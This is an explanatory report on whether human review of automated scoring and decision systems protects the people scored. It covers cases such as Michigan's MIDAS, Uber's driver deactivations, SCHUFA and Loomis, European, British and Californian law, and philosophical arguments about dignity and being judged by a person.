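# Human review of automated analysis: does it protect dignity, autonomy, justice or transparency?

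## What is a human in the loop, and what is the person supposed to protect?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve or correct a computer system's output in individual cases, or be able to reverse it. Banks, employers, hospitals, police forces and welfare agencies use software to score and sort people, and they often promise that a person checks the result. Whether this check protects the people being scored depends on what the reviewer can see and change, and on what the organisation wants from the reviewer.

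*Automated analysis* is software that turns data about a person into a score, label, summary or recommendation. The *person analysed* is the individual the output describes. She is seldom the system's user. When a lender uses a credit score, for example, the score affects the applicant. The *reviewer* is the human whose job is to check the output before or after it takes effect. A reviewer who departs from the output *overrides* it.

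*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) deliberately defines a human in the loop minimally, as anyone who takes part in an individual decision alongside an algorithm. The definition does not depend on whether the person achieves anything, because the laws surveyed in the paper regularly put people into automated processes without making sure that they can do the job. It therefore includes a clerk who approves every result in two seconds. Other writers reserve the term for people with real influence. The choice of term matters less than whether the review is meaningful or nominal. Review is *meaningful* when the reviewer has the information, authority, competence and time to reach a different result, and *nominal* when it exists on paper but cannot or does not change results.

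In a hypothetical benefits office, software processes every claim and flags some claimants for suspected fraud. A caseworker opens each flagged file and either clears the flag or confirms it, in which case the office stops the payments. One flagged claimant is honest. Her bank deposits doubled for two months because her sister lent her money, but the software has no field for family loans.

The office is invented, but Michigan's unemployment insurance agency ran a similar system, called MIDAS, without the caseworker. Crootof and colleagues recount that MIDAS flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, and charged them. If they did not answer, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44 per cent of the fraud allegations were still wrong. The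 reviewed cases may already have differed from the others, so the gap is a poor measure of how much review reduced errors. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every fraud determination.

### The label comes before the decision

In the invented office, the software labels the claimant a suspected fraudster, and then the caseworker decides what to do about it. In *Minding the machine*, the data protection scholar Bygrave (2000) divides profiling into the same two steps: generating a profile by inferring a person's characteristics from patterns in data, and applying it by treating the person in light of those characteristics. He adds that the steps can blur in practice. Harm can begin when the profile is generated, but the reviewer is normally involved only when it is applied.

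A system's output can influence the person who makes the final decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data handling in the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017, Durham Constabulary in England deployed a tool that sorted people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool, and observers noted that its scores guided the choice between charging a suspect and releasing him onto a rehabilitation programme. The EDPS treats this as a classic case of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's output when other available evidence contradicts it. That classification goes a little beyond the evidence, because the example relies on what observers noted and doesn't count the cases in which officers had reason to disagree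 with the tool.

The label can also do damage without changing the decision. Bygrave imagines an employer who hires an applicant based only on a psychometric test. She may still find the test demeaning, and it may have missed that she was qualified for a better post. In another of his examples, a bank's automated loan service offers a customer terms she thinks are favourable, although the program has ignored facts about her life that would have qualified her for a larger loan on easier terms. She will not complain, because she does not know that anything went wrong.

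The benefits claimant can be harmed in similar ways even if the caseworker clears her, because he has already read her bank statements. The office may also keep the flag on file, where it could affect next year's score, and a colleague who later sees "suspected fraud, cleared" may remember only the suspicion. A reviewer who can only confirm or clear the flag cannot prevent any of this.

### Before, during or after

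The caseworker in the invented office reviews each flag before it takes effect. The office could instead let flags stop payments automatically while he watches the cases on a screen and can step in when something looks wrong. People often describe a supervisor in that role as "on" the loop, though Crootof and colleagues count him as in it. The office could also let every flag take effect unwatched and give him the files of people who appeal.

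These differences in workflow determine who bears the harm of a mistake until it is corrected. If a caseworker checks the output first, the claimant loses some privacy to a wrong flag and may face a delay. Under monitoring, her protection depends on someone noticing her case among thousands. If the review comes on appeal, she has already missed the rent and has to start the process herself, which is hard if she does not know that software was involved. The EDPS notes that people are not always aware of this. It regards real-time oversight as the most consequential because the operator can still intervene before the output takes effect.

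In an appeal, somebody hears from the claimant, which is an advantage over the other positions. A caseworker who confirms flags at his desk may never speak to her. *Contestation* means that the person analysed disputes a result, gives her own account and receives a reasoned answer, so she has to take part, in person or at least by telephone.

These design choices also determine much of what the reviewer can achieve. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies how different set-ups fail and argues that the failures are often outside the human's control. It also finds that British and EU law focuses on certain set-ups, which may not produce the results legislators want. None of the caseworker's possible positions includes the people who chose the training data or set the score at which a case counts as suspicious. Crootof and colleagues call their own definition misleading because it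 singles out the human at the moment of decision and overlooks the others involved.

### Four things the claimant could demand

If the claimant finds out about the flag, she could object on grounds of dignity, autonomy, justice or transparency, and each principle requires something different.

She might appeal to dignity and say that the office has treated her as a mere object, a row in a table with too high a number at the end. Crootof and colleagues admit that dignity is hard to define and harder to quantify. They describe it as respect for individuals and for their freedom to determine their own lives, and contrast it with reducing a person to a thing.

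Or she might say that nobody asked her, when one question would have revealed the loan from her sister. This is a claim to autonomy, to a say in what happens to her, and she could make it even if the office had reached the right answer without her.

The simplest complaint is that the flag is wrong. For her, justice would mean getting the correct result and the same result as others in her position. Those demands can conflict. *Individual justice* means deciding a case on its own particulars and not only on its category. Crootof and colleagues point out that if such tailoring becomes the default, an algorithmic system loses the fairness of treating like cases alike. A caseworker could look at the particulars each time and still accept the story about the sister's loan on Monday and reject an identical one on Friday.

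Transparency is her claim to know how and why the office reached its result. Without it, she may not be able to tell whether she has any of the other complaints.

One arrangement can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. A caseworker with the full file and plenty of time might clear every false flag without telling the claimant. That would do her justice, but she would have had no say and would learn nothing. If an official listens to her whole story of the loan but cannot remove the flag, she may feel respected until the letter arrives. An expert who explains exactly how the software scored her, but cannot change the score, gives her transparency and leaves her with the wrong result. The powers a reviewer needs therefore depend on the purpose of the review. Crootof and colleagues observe that someone who corrects errors must be able to change the output, while someone who gives genuine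 reasons needs insight into the output but doesn't need the power to change it.

### Nine roles, and who gains from them

Policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely spell out what that person should do. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles to make policymakers choose. They call the list illustrative and note that one person often fills several roles at once. The roles and their descriptions in the table come from the paper, but the column on who gains is this report's inference from those descriptions.

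| Role | What the human is there to do | Who mainly gains |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit the result to the circumstances, counteract bias | The person analysed, when the mistake would have hurt her; otherwise the institution |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | The institution and the people analysed |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | The person analysed, if the reasons are the real ones; otherwise the institution |
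| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of those whom the decision affects | The person analysed |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | The person analysed, if the reviewer had real power; otherwise the institution |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that someone has done something about the risks | The institution |
| Friction | Slow the process down | The person analysed, where speed does the harm |
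| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | The reviewer |
| Interface | Enter data, translate jargon, pass on results | The institution, and whoever would struggle with the software alone |

Only the dignitary role is defined as serving the claimant, and the paper distinguishes two arguments for it. In the strong version, the mere presence of a human makes a decision less objectifying. In the weaker version, which the paper calls perhaps the more palatable, the human must do something for the claimant, such as take account of her circumstances or let her contest the result.

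People usually expect the human in the loop to correct errors, and this can help the person analysed. The paper gives the example of a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. If the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them, a physician who knows this can adjust the estimate. But in a benefits office, correction can serve the office rather than the claimant. A caseworker who spends his day looking for fraud that the software missed is also correcting errors, but this does not help the claimant with the generous sister.

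Giving reasons can also serve either the person affected or the office. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. An office could therefore gain acceptance by having a human present the software's decisions, whether or not the human's explanation is accurate. Whom accountability serves depends on whether the human who takes the blame could have changed the outcome.

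According to the paper, the warm-body role puts the worth of the human in the loop ahead of the people the system acts on. Professionals with jobs to protect seldom describe it that way. They say they are needed to catch errors, which may also be true, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whose interest a given reviewer serves.

### How Europe came to require a human

The idea entered data protection law in France in 1978. The text printed by the French Senate opens by declaring that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, private life or liberties. Its second article, in the translation that Bygrave quotes, bars courts from basing any appraisal of human conduct on automatic processing that describes someone's profile or personality. Government and private decisions may use such processing but may not rest *solely* on it, and that restriction introduced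 the human in the loop. A separate article lets people know and dispute the data and logic used against them, so the French legislature did not leave transparency and contestation to the reviewer.

Very few countries had such provisions before the European Union adopted its data protection directive in 1995. Article 15 of the directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate traits such as their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has since replaced it. In this context, a *solely automated decision* is one that an organisation makes with no meaningful human involvement.

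The European Commission gave more than one reason for the rule. In 1990 it wrote that individuals have an interest in participating in important decisions about them, which they could not do if institutions judged them on their "data shadow" alone. By 1992 it also worried that a human decision-maker might give too much weight to a machine's results because they look objective, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". That is an awkward reason for a rule that relies on human decision-makers. Bygrave, who quotes both passages, also reads into them a concern for human dignity, though the quoted words are about participation and responsibility.

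Dignity nonetheless came to define the European position. In *The right to a human in the loop*, Jones (2017) compares the making of data protection and privacy law in Europe and the United States and finds two legal constructions of automation, each rooted in its own culture. European law gave people a right to a human in order to protect the dignity of the person analysed, while American law promoted full automation as a way to establish and celebrate the fairness and objectivity of computers. In the benefits office example, the European approach responds to the claimant who feels treated as an object, and the American approach to the claimant who fears a prejudiced caseworker. The difference showed in 2000, when the two sides agreed "safe harbor" conditions for sending personal data across the Atlantic. Bygrave found that these conditions did not include the principle of Article 15.

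The contrast has since faded. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, saw American law moving in the European direction, especially in criminal justice. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, reports that emerging American and European legislation leaned towards requiring a human, most strongly where the stakes were highest. Lobel thinks this is perverse, given the evidence that automation performs well in fields such as health care and transport. Huq also observed that no jurisdiction had precisely defined what a right to a human decision entails.

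## When does the law accept that a human was really involved?

In the European Union, the main test comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Stopping someone's benefits is significant enough, but suggesting a film normally is not.

Although the article is worded as a "right not to be subject to" such a decision, it is in effect a ban. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, reads it as a general prohibition, under which a human has to review the result before the decision becomes final. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation can breach the article even if the person affected never invokes it.

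The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision to software if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has given explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, such as health records. The invented benefits office would probably rely on a statute, so the claimant's chance to explain her sister's loan would depend on the safeguards in that statute.

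Under Article 22, a human can be involved before an automated result takes effect, which keeps the decision outside the ban, or afterwards, at the request of the person the decision affects. Levitina holds that the same standard of meaningful involvement applies in both cases.

### How a reviewer can take protection away

If the caseworker's review of the flag counts as meaningful, the decision to stop the payments is not solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply and the office needs none of its exceptions. The claimant keeps her general rights under the GDPR, such as access to her data and correction of errors, but she cannot use Article 22 to demand review by a second person, give her side or contest the result. The office may also conclude that it need not tell her how the software works, because the GDPR ties that duty to decisions under Article 22.

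There is a case for this arrangement. A claimant also has no rights under Article 22 when an official decides without any software, and a caseworker who really studies her file may do more for her than a right to complain later. But the office itself judges whether its reviewer is good enough, and it saves effort by concluding that he is. The claimant needs information about the process to show that his check was nominal, and she may get that information only if the check was in fact nominal.

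Levitina likewise says that people who do not know software was involved can hardly detect a breach, and that organisations may practise "compliance washing", satisfying the rules without protecting anyone. European regulators recommend telling people about automation even when Article 22 does not apply, but organisations can ignore a recommendation. Levitina wants organisations to disclose automation in every case, along with how much the human contributed.

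Organisations seem to overestimate how much their own reviewers contribute. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers about recruitment software. According to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, many of them described their tools as support for human decisions, while the ICO's evidence suggested that often no human was meaningfully involved. The employers took part voluntarily, so the finding doesn't show how common this is across the labour market. Some of them may simply have misunderstood the rule, but their applicants still risked losing the safeguards.

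### When a human does not count

In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has since replaced, issued guidelines to stop organisations from avoiding Article 22 by adding a token reviewer. As Levitina summarises them, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider several sources of information. If someone applies automatically generated profiles to people without any real influence on the outcome, their involvement does not exempt the decision from Article 22.

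The Amsterdam Court of Appeal judged such a claim in April 2023, after Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal over alleged fraud. Uber argued that software only raised the suspicion, and that specialists in its risk team in Kraków investigated before two of them agreed on a deactivation. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court considered the human contribution little more than symbolic, because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge these employees had and nobody had heard the drivers' side. The judgment helps people in the drivers' position because the company, which holds the records, had to show that the review was real.

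In a later case against Uber, the Dutch data protection authority found decisions with no human reviewer at all, and in August 2026 it fined the company 824,990,000 euros. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that received the complaints, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations.

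Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The company also called the fine disproportionate, in part because low ratings had led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. That figure excludes other years, deactivations for other reasons, and suspensions for suspected fraud, which Uber described as usually brief.

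The company also pointed to its human reviews and to drivers' opportunity to dispute a suspension. But a driver who wins such a dispute still loses the income from the days in between. A review that starts after the suspension also cannot make the suspension itself a human decision. By 8 October 2026, according to the EDPB, Uber had ended the violations and appealed against the fine, and no court had given a final ruling.

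The 2023 judgment suggests that a company would need to put an employee into the process and also be able to show what that employee knew and did. A company that looked only at the fine might conclude that adding the employee was enough.

### When the score is already the decision

Uber ran both the software and the review. In consumer lending, one company often produces the score and another makes the decision, so each can say the other is responsible. The Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21 on SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA about the score it had supplied. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

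The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every instance. The Court of Justice also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, which knew how the score arose, and the bank would usually be unable to give her one. (In 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court went on to spell out what such an explanation must contain.)

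The judgment applies the legal test closer to the point where the harm starts. Bygrave's distinction between generating a profile and applying it had placed the reviewer in the second step, but under the judgment the first step can already trigger the ban. If the bank nearly always follows the score, an employee's signature on the refusal does not exempt the score from the ban.

The reach of this reasoning is less clear. The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender counts as drawing strongly on it. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, because a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate score. The court's concern about a gap between two companies applies less directly to the benefits office, where one organisation holds both the software and the file. The claimant could still argue that the flag was the real decision, but she would have to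 extend the court's reasoning.

An American court had considered a similar dependence seven years earlier and required less. In State v. Loomis (2016), a Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after reading a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis objected that he could not check the scores because the company kept its method secret, and that they described groups of offenders, not him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits.

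The trial judge later said that the scores only corroborated his own view and that he would have passed the same sentence without them, and the supreme court accepted this. But a judge who has already seen "high risk" cannot easily know what he would have thought without it, and the defendant has no way to test his claim. The Luxembourg court instead looked at how lenders generally behave once they have the score, which an outsider can measure.

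### Britain: automate first, review on request

UK law still treats decisions differently if they lack meaningful human involvement, but the rules for those decisions changed on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the old Article 22. The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. An organisation may now make significant decisions by software alone in most circumstances, but it must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, and ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement.

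Unlike the EU regulation, the new law expressly defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft of 31 March 2026 whose consultation closed on 29 May, explains what the regulator expects. The reviewer should be able to influence the outcome and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and consider the data and factors behind the decision. The review has to take place before the organisation applies the decision to the person.

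The draft excludes several kinds of involvement that a company might want to count. Entering the data is not enough, and neither is designing the system, because the design work happens long before anyone's case arises. Spot checks are also insufficient, because no human reviews the cases that aren't selected. The ICO also wants the organisation to record how the human took part, and a claimant's lawyer could request that record.

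One of the draft's examples is more lenient than this list. An automated clocking-in system reports how many times an employee has been late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement, although the example does not mention anyone asking the employee why he was late. The manager could have read every entry correctly and still have missed a good reason for the lateness, such as a cancelled train.

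### The AI Act and California's law on dismissals

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The companies are also expected to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric traits, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

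These duties do not apply yet because the EU legislature postponed them in June 2026, when it adopted the AI part of the EU's reform package. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that high-risk duties would start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

California has passed a narrower rule for discipline and dismissal at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post that relies largely on law firms' readings of the bill, describes its requirements. An employer may not discipline or fire someone solely on the output of an automated system. If the employer relies *primarily* on that output, a human reviewer must first corroborate it with supporting information, such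 as personnel records, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

The post compares this with Amazon's defence of its warehouse software in 2019. A lawyer for the company had written that the system generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors, and Amazon answered that supervisors could override it. SmarterArticles considers that close, on paper, to what California now requires, but SB 947 is stricter. A supervisor who can override a termination may let it through by doing nothing, whereas under SB 947 the employer cannot act until somebody has found support for it. How much this protects a worker will depend on what counts as support. Earlier warnings from the same software in a personnel file, for example, would be poor corroboration.

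### The attempt to loosen Article 22

Meanwhile the European Commission has tried to change the EU's own rule through its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital legislation. The package reached the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, in November 2025. The proposed wording, which appears in the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would replace the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a statement that organisations may take them only under the same three conditions. An automated decision could also count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

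That last phrase matters most. Today, a lender that could easily have employees assess loan applications has difficulty arguing that full automation is *necessary* for the contract. Under the proposal, having employees who could do the work would no longer weaken that argument. Applicants would keep their right to human intervention after the decision, because the amendment does not change the paragraph on safeguards, but more people would reach a human only after being refused. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

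The governments removed the change from their first compromise text, and EDRi welcomed the removal in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published on 17 March. A milder version returned in the second compromise. According to the Council of the EU's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), that text kept the prohibition and its exceptions but put the looser reading of "necessary" in Recital 38, part of the preamble. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret articles, so a lender could cite this one to argue for much of what the Commission had wanted.

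The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the changes to the GDPR without mentioning automated decisions, so it does not show whether the April wording survived. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February. Until a new law takes effect, the current Article 22 applies.

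### What the tests share, and whom they leave out

These rules differ, but they set similar criteria for a reviewer. Authority is the least controversial. A human who cannot change the result does not count under the Working Party's guidelines or the ICO's draft, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers can reverse an output. Competence also appears in all three, and Uber's case in Amsterdam suffered because its evidence did not show that its reviewers were competent. Levitina nevertheless criticises the GDPR for setting no quality requirements for reviewers, so each organisation has to decide for itself what makes a reviewer competent.

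The rules differ more on what information the reviewer should use. Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer considers the data behind the decision, while the Working Party wanted several sources and California calls for corroboration. This difference could decide the claimant's case, because a caseworker who sees only the data the software used will find two months of doubled deposits and confirm the flag.

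Time is the weakest part of the test. The ICO says when the review must happen, but its draft, Article 22 and Article 14 set no minimum length for it. A regulator or court can infer from a very short review that nobody really considered the case, but it must first obtain the records. These provisions barely address working conditions, including whether ordinary workloads leave enough time for a proper review.

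Each rule also has its own gaps:

| Rule | When it requires a human | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before a significant decision, or on request where an exception applies | People whose reviewer passes the test but never hears them; labels that do not lead to a significant decision |
| Loomis | At sentencing, where the judge must decide | The defendant's wish to examine how the tool reached its score |
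| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | On request, after a solely automated decision | People who do not ask, and whatever the others lose while they wait |
| AI Act, Article 14 | While a high-risk system is in use | People analysed by other systems; anyone who wants a say in her own case |
| California, SB 947 | Before discipline or dismissal that rests primarily on software | Applicants for jobs; workers whose employer gives the software a smaller role; anyone who wants to sue under the act |

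SB 947 creates the same incentive as Article 22, but at a different threshold. An employer that adds enough human judgement to stop relying "primarily" on the software no longer has to corroborate the software's output or notify the worker. Even where the act applies, the worker is notified only after the employer has used the system. According to SmarterArticles, the penalty is at most 500 dollars per violation, and only public authorities can enforce it.

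Both the EU and the UK provisions limit the right to be heard in an odd way. If software alone decided a claimant's case, she can often insist on giving her side to a human. If a qualified caseworker reviewed her file first, these provisions do not entitle her to speak to him, although he may be the one person who could have cleared the software's flag before her payments stopped. She would need to rely on other law for that right, such as the administrative law that governs the benefits office.

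## Does being judged by a person protect dignity?

The legal tests concern whether a reviewer could have changed the result, not why the reviewer should be human. Suppose the benefits office bought software that was as accurate as its best caseworker. The claimant might still object that no person had judged her. If that objection is valid, her claim to human review doesn't depend on the reviewer catching mistakes.

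A right to be judged by a person is harder to defend than it sounds. An abstract for a talk on the "right to a human decision", posted on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events listing, calls justifying it "a surprisingly involved – though not impossible – enterprise". The defence rests mainly on four arguments. Each requires something different of the caseworker, and one who merely confirms the automated flag meets almost none of these requirements.

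### Treating a person as a thing

The most familiar argument is the complaint about objectification:

1. An institution must not treat a person merely as a thing.
2. An institution that acts on a score alone treats her as a bundle of measurements, because nothing else about her can affect the result.
3. A human decision-maker can respond to her as an individual.
4. So a human should make the decisions that matter to her.

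Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that someone going through perhaps the worst experience of her life deserves a judgement about her own case, but a statistical system gives her a report about people who share her postcode. Susienka draws on the scholar Nassim JafariNaimi, who finds a similar fault in the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a bystander can save several people by pushing a fat man in front of a runaway trolley. The reader learns nothing about the man except his weight. When JafariNaimi replaces him with a pregnant woman or a teenage brother, the puzzle becomes much harder to discuss calmly.

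Susienka goes too far in adding that probability tells us nothing about an individual case. A patient who hears that nine in ten people with her condition recover has learned something about her own prospects. A statistic does leave out whatever nobody recorded, such as the sister's loan, and an office that relies on it alone has treated the claimant badly. But the office could fix this without a human decision-maker. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), one person interviewed about automated decisions suggested asking applicants more questions or just making the algorithm more complicated.

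Officials also treat people as cases. A caseworker who looks only at the fields the software used reduces the claimant to those fields just as thoroughly as the software does. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* opens with a passage from Plato that illustrates this, although Tasioulas uses it for a different purpose. Plato describes slave doctors who rush from patient to patient, prescribe by trial and error, explain nothing and listen to nobody. The doctor who treats free citizens questions the patient, explains the illness and prescribes only with consent. Tasioulas compares the slave doctor to a machine-learning system, but the slave doctor is human, and his patients still get no explanation or chance to be heard.

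The complaint about objectification therefore supports what Crootof and colleagues call the weaker version of the dignitary role, in which the human has to do something for the claimant. It gives little support to the idea that a human's presence alone is enough. An automated process that let her report the loan and took it into account would treat her less like an object than a clerk who never looked up from his screen would.

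### Someone has to own the decision

Susienka's main argument starts from *recognition respect* and does not depend on missing information. Recognition respect, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall described in 1977, is the respect people can claim because they are human moral agents, whatever their merits.

1. Everyone has a claim to recognition respect.
2. When a decision touches someone's life or liberty, this respect requires a moral agent who understands what it means for her, endorses it and takes responsibility for it. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight".
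3. An AI system cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
4. So leaving such a decision to an AI system fails to respect her, even if human experts would have reached the same answer.

In the abstract, Susienka describes some machine decisions as an injustice in themselves. In the article, Susienka claims only a risk of degrading human dignity in "at least some" high-stakes cases, and leaves the public to decide which. The main examples are judges and doctors, who already have particular duties to the people they judge or treat. Philosophers often worry that nobody will be responsible when a machine makes a mistake, whereas Susienka is concerned with a gap that remains when the machine is right.

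Two hypothetical defendants each receive five years in prison, and both sentences are correct. One judge has thought about what the sentence will do to the defendant's children and is prepared to say that he imposes it anyway. In the other case, an official reads out a figure from a screen. It is natural to feel that the second defendant has missed out on something.

The feeling is less reliable when the results differ. If the software would have correctly given three years and the conscientious judge wrongly gives five, the defendant is taken seriously but spends two extra years in prison. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that someone who has suffered from biased courts might prefer an AI judge. The argument identifies a loss in being judged by software but leaves open how much accuracy is worth giving up to avoid it.

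Susienka's argument also doesn't favour every human over every machine. On Susienka's account, recognition respect fails whenever nobody bears the weight of a decision, and a judge who signs forty orders without reading them doesn't bear it. An agency that tests its software for years because it fears accusing innocent people may show them more respect than one that hands their files to whoever is free. Susienka could reply that the careful agency still hasn't looked at the particular person being judged, but a judge who signs orders unread hasn't either.

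The position of a reviewer is harder to settle. At one point Susienka writes that dignity requires a human agent to endorse the judgement for this particular person, which a reviewer might do. Later the article doubts that a human with the power to override is enough, because the pressure to conform will make overrides rare and the review puts distance between the decision-maker and the person affected. (Susienka also fears that reviewers will take the blame for systems they barely control.)

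These passages are consistent if endorsing a decision means more than clicking to approve it. A caseworker who works through the claimant's file, forms his own view and finds it matches the software's flag can truthfully say that he stopped her payments. If he merely saw no reason to object, he can say only that he did not prevent the stoppage. To own a decision, a person seems to have to make it himself and treat the software's output as advice. The judge in the Loomis case claimed such ownership when he said he would have passed the same sentence without the risk scores.

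### One human judging another

For Tasioulas, much of the value lies in the relationship between the person who judges and the person before him. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he speaks of the reciprocity and solidarity that are possible "when one human stands in judgment over another human". His chapter asks whether AI could replace judges of the kind who hear appeals. He deliberately picks favourable ground for the machine, the consistent application of existing law, and sets aside mercy and democratic accountability. His argument runs roughly as follows:

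1. The rule of law matters mainly because it respects people's *rational autonomy*, their capacity to weigh reasons and act on them.
2. It respects that capacity fully only if officials use it too, by committing themselves to the law and to each decision, and by answering for that decision to the person affected.
3. AI systems as we know them cannot commit themselves to anything.
4. So a machine's decision lacks something valuable even when it matches the law.

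Tasioulas's main opponent is the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who holds that "what matters is the result, not the process". Volokh would accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as those of human judges. Tasioulas replies that a litigant who loses may disagree fiercely with the judgment and still value having had a human judge consider the law and take responsibility for the result.

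Tasioulas cites as evidence the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even knowing that a human might make more errors. Dhami would choose the algorithm, but Tasioulas thinks the offenders are responding to a genuine value. They might also hope to persuade a human judge to give them a lighter sentence, which would be a sensible reason but has little to do with reciprocity.

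Supporters of AI judges can reply that humans remain responsible, because somebody designed the system and somebody chose to use it. Tasioulas calls this a vitally important point, but he distinguishes answering to everyone a system affects from answering to one person for the decision in that person's case. The manager who bought the benefits office's fraud software could tell the claimant why he chose it, but not why her payments stopped, because he never made a decision about her.

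Another objection is that real judges often fall short of the ideal. Tasioulas answers that human judges can always do better, which gives people something to hope for. That is a reasonable point for a government deciding how to run its courts, since it can train or replace judges, but it is little comfort to a defendant whose own judge isn't listening.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, take reciprocity more literally, arguing that people who judge others should be open to the same judgement themselves. Their leading example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be on trial. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role reversal makes mercy easier, and that nobody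 could automate mercy even in principle. However, Tasioulas observes that legal rules can themselves contain mercy, as when sentencing guidelines allow a lighter sentence for repentance. Software could apply such a rule, although one may doubt whether the result would still be mercy.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role reversal serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. Democracy may need it only while judges are human. The strength of this objection depends on the end. If role reversal is meant to restrain judges who might favour people like themselves, the objection has some force, because software has no people like itself to favour, though it may carry its makers' biases. If the purpose is for equals to govern one another, nothing can replace it. Role reversal is also often only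 theoretical, since a judge with a house and a pension is unlikely to stand trial for stealing food.

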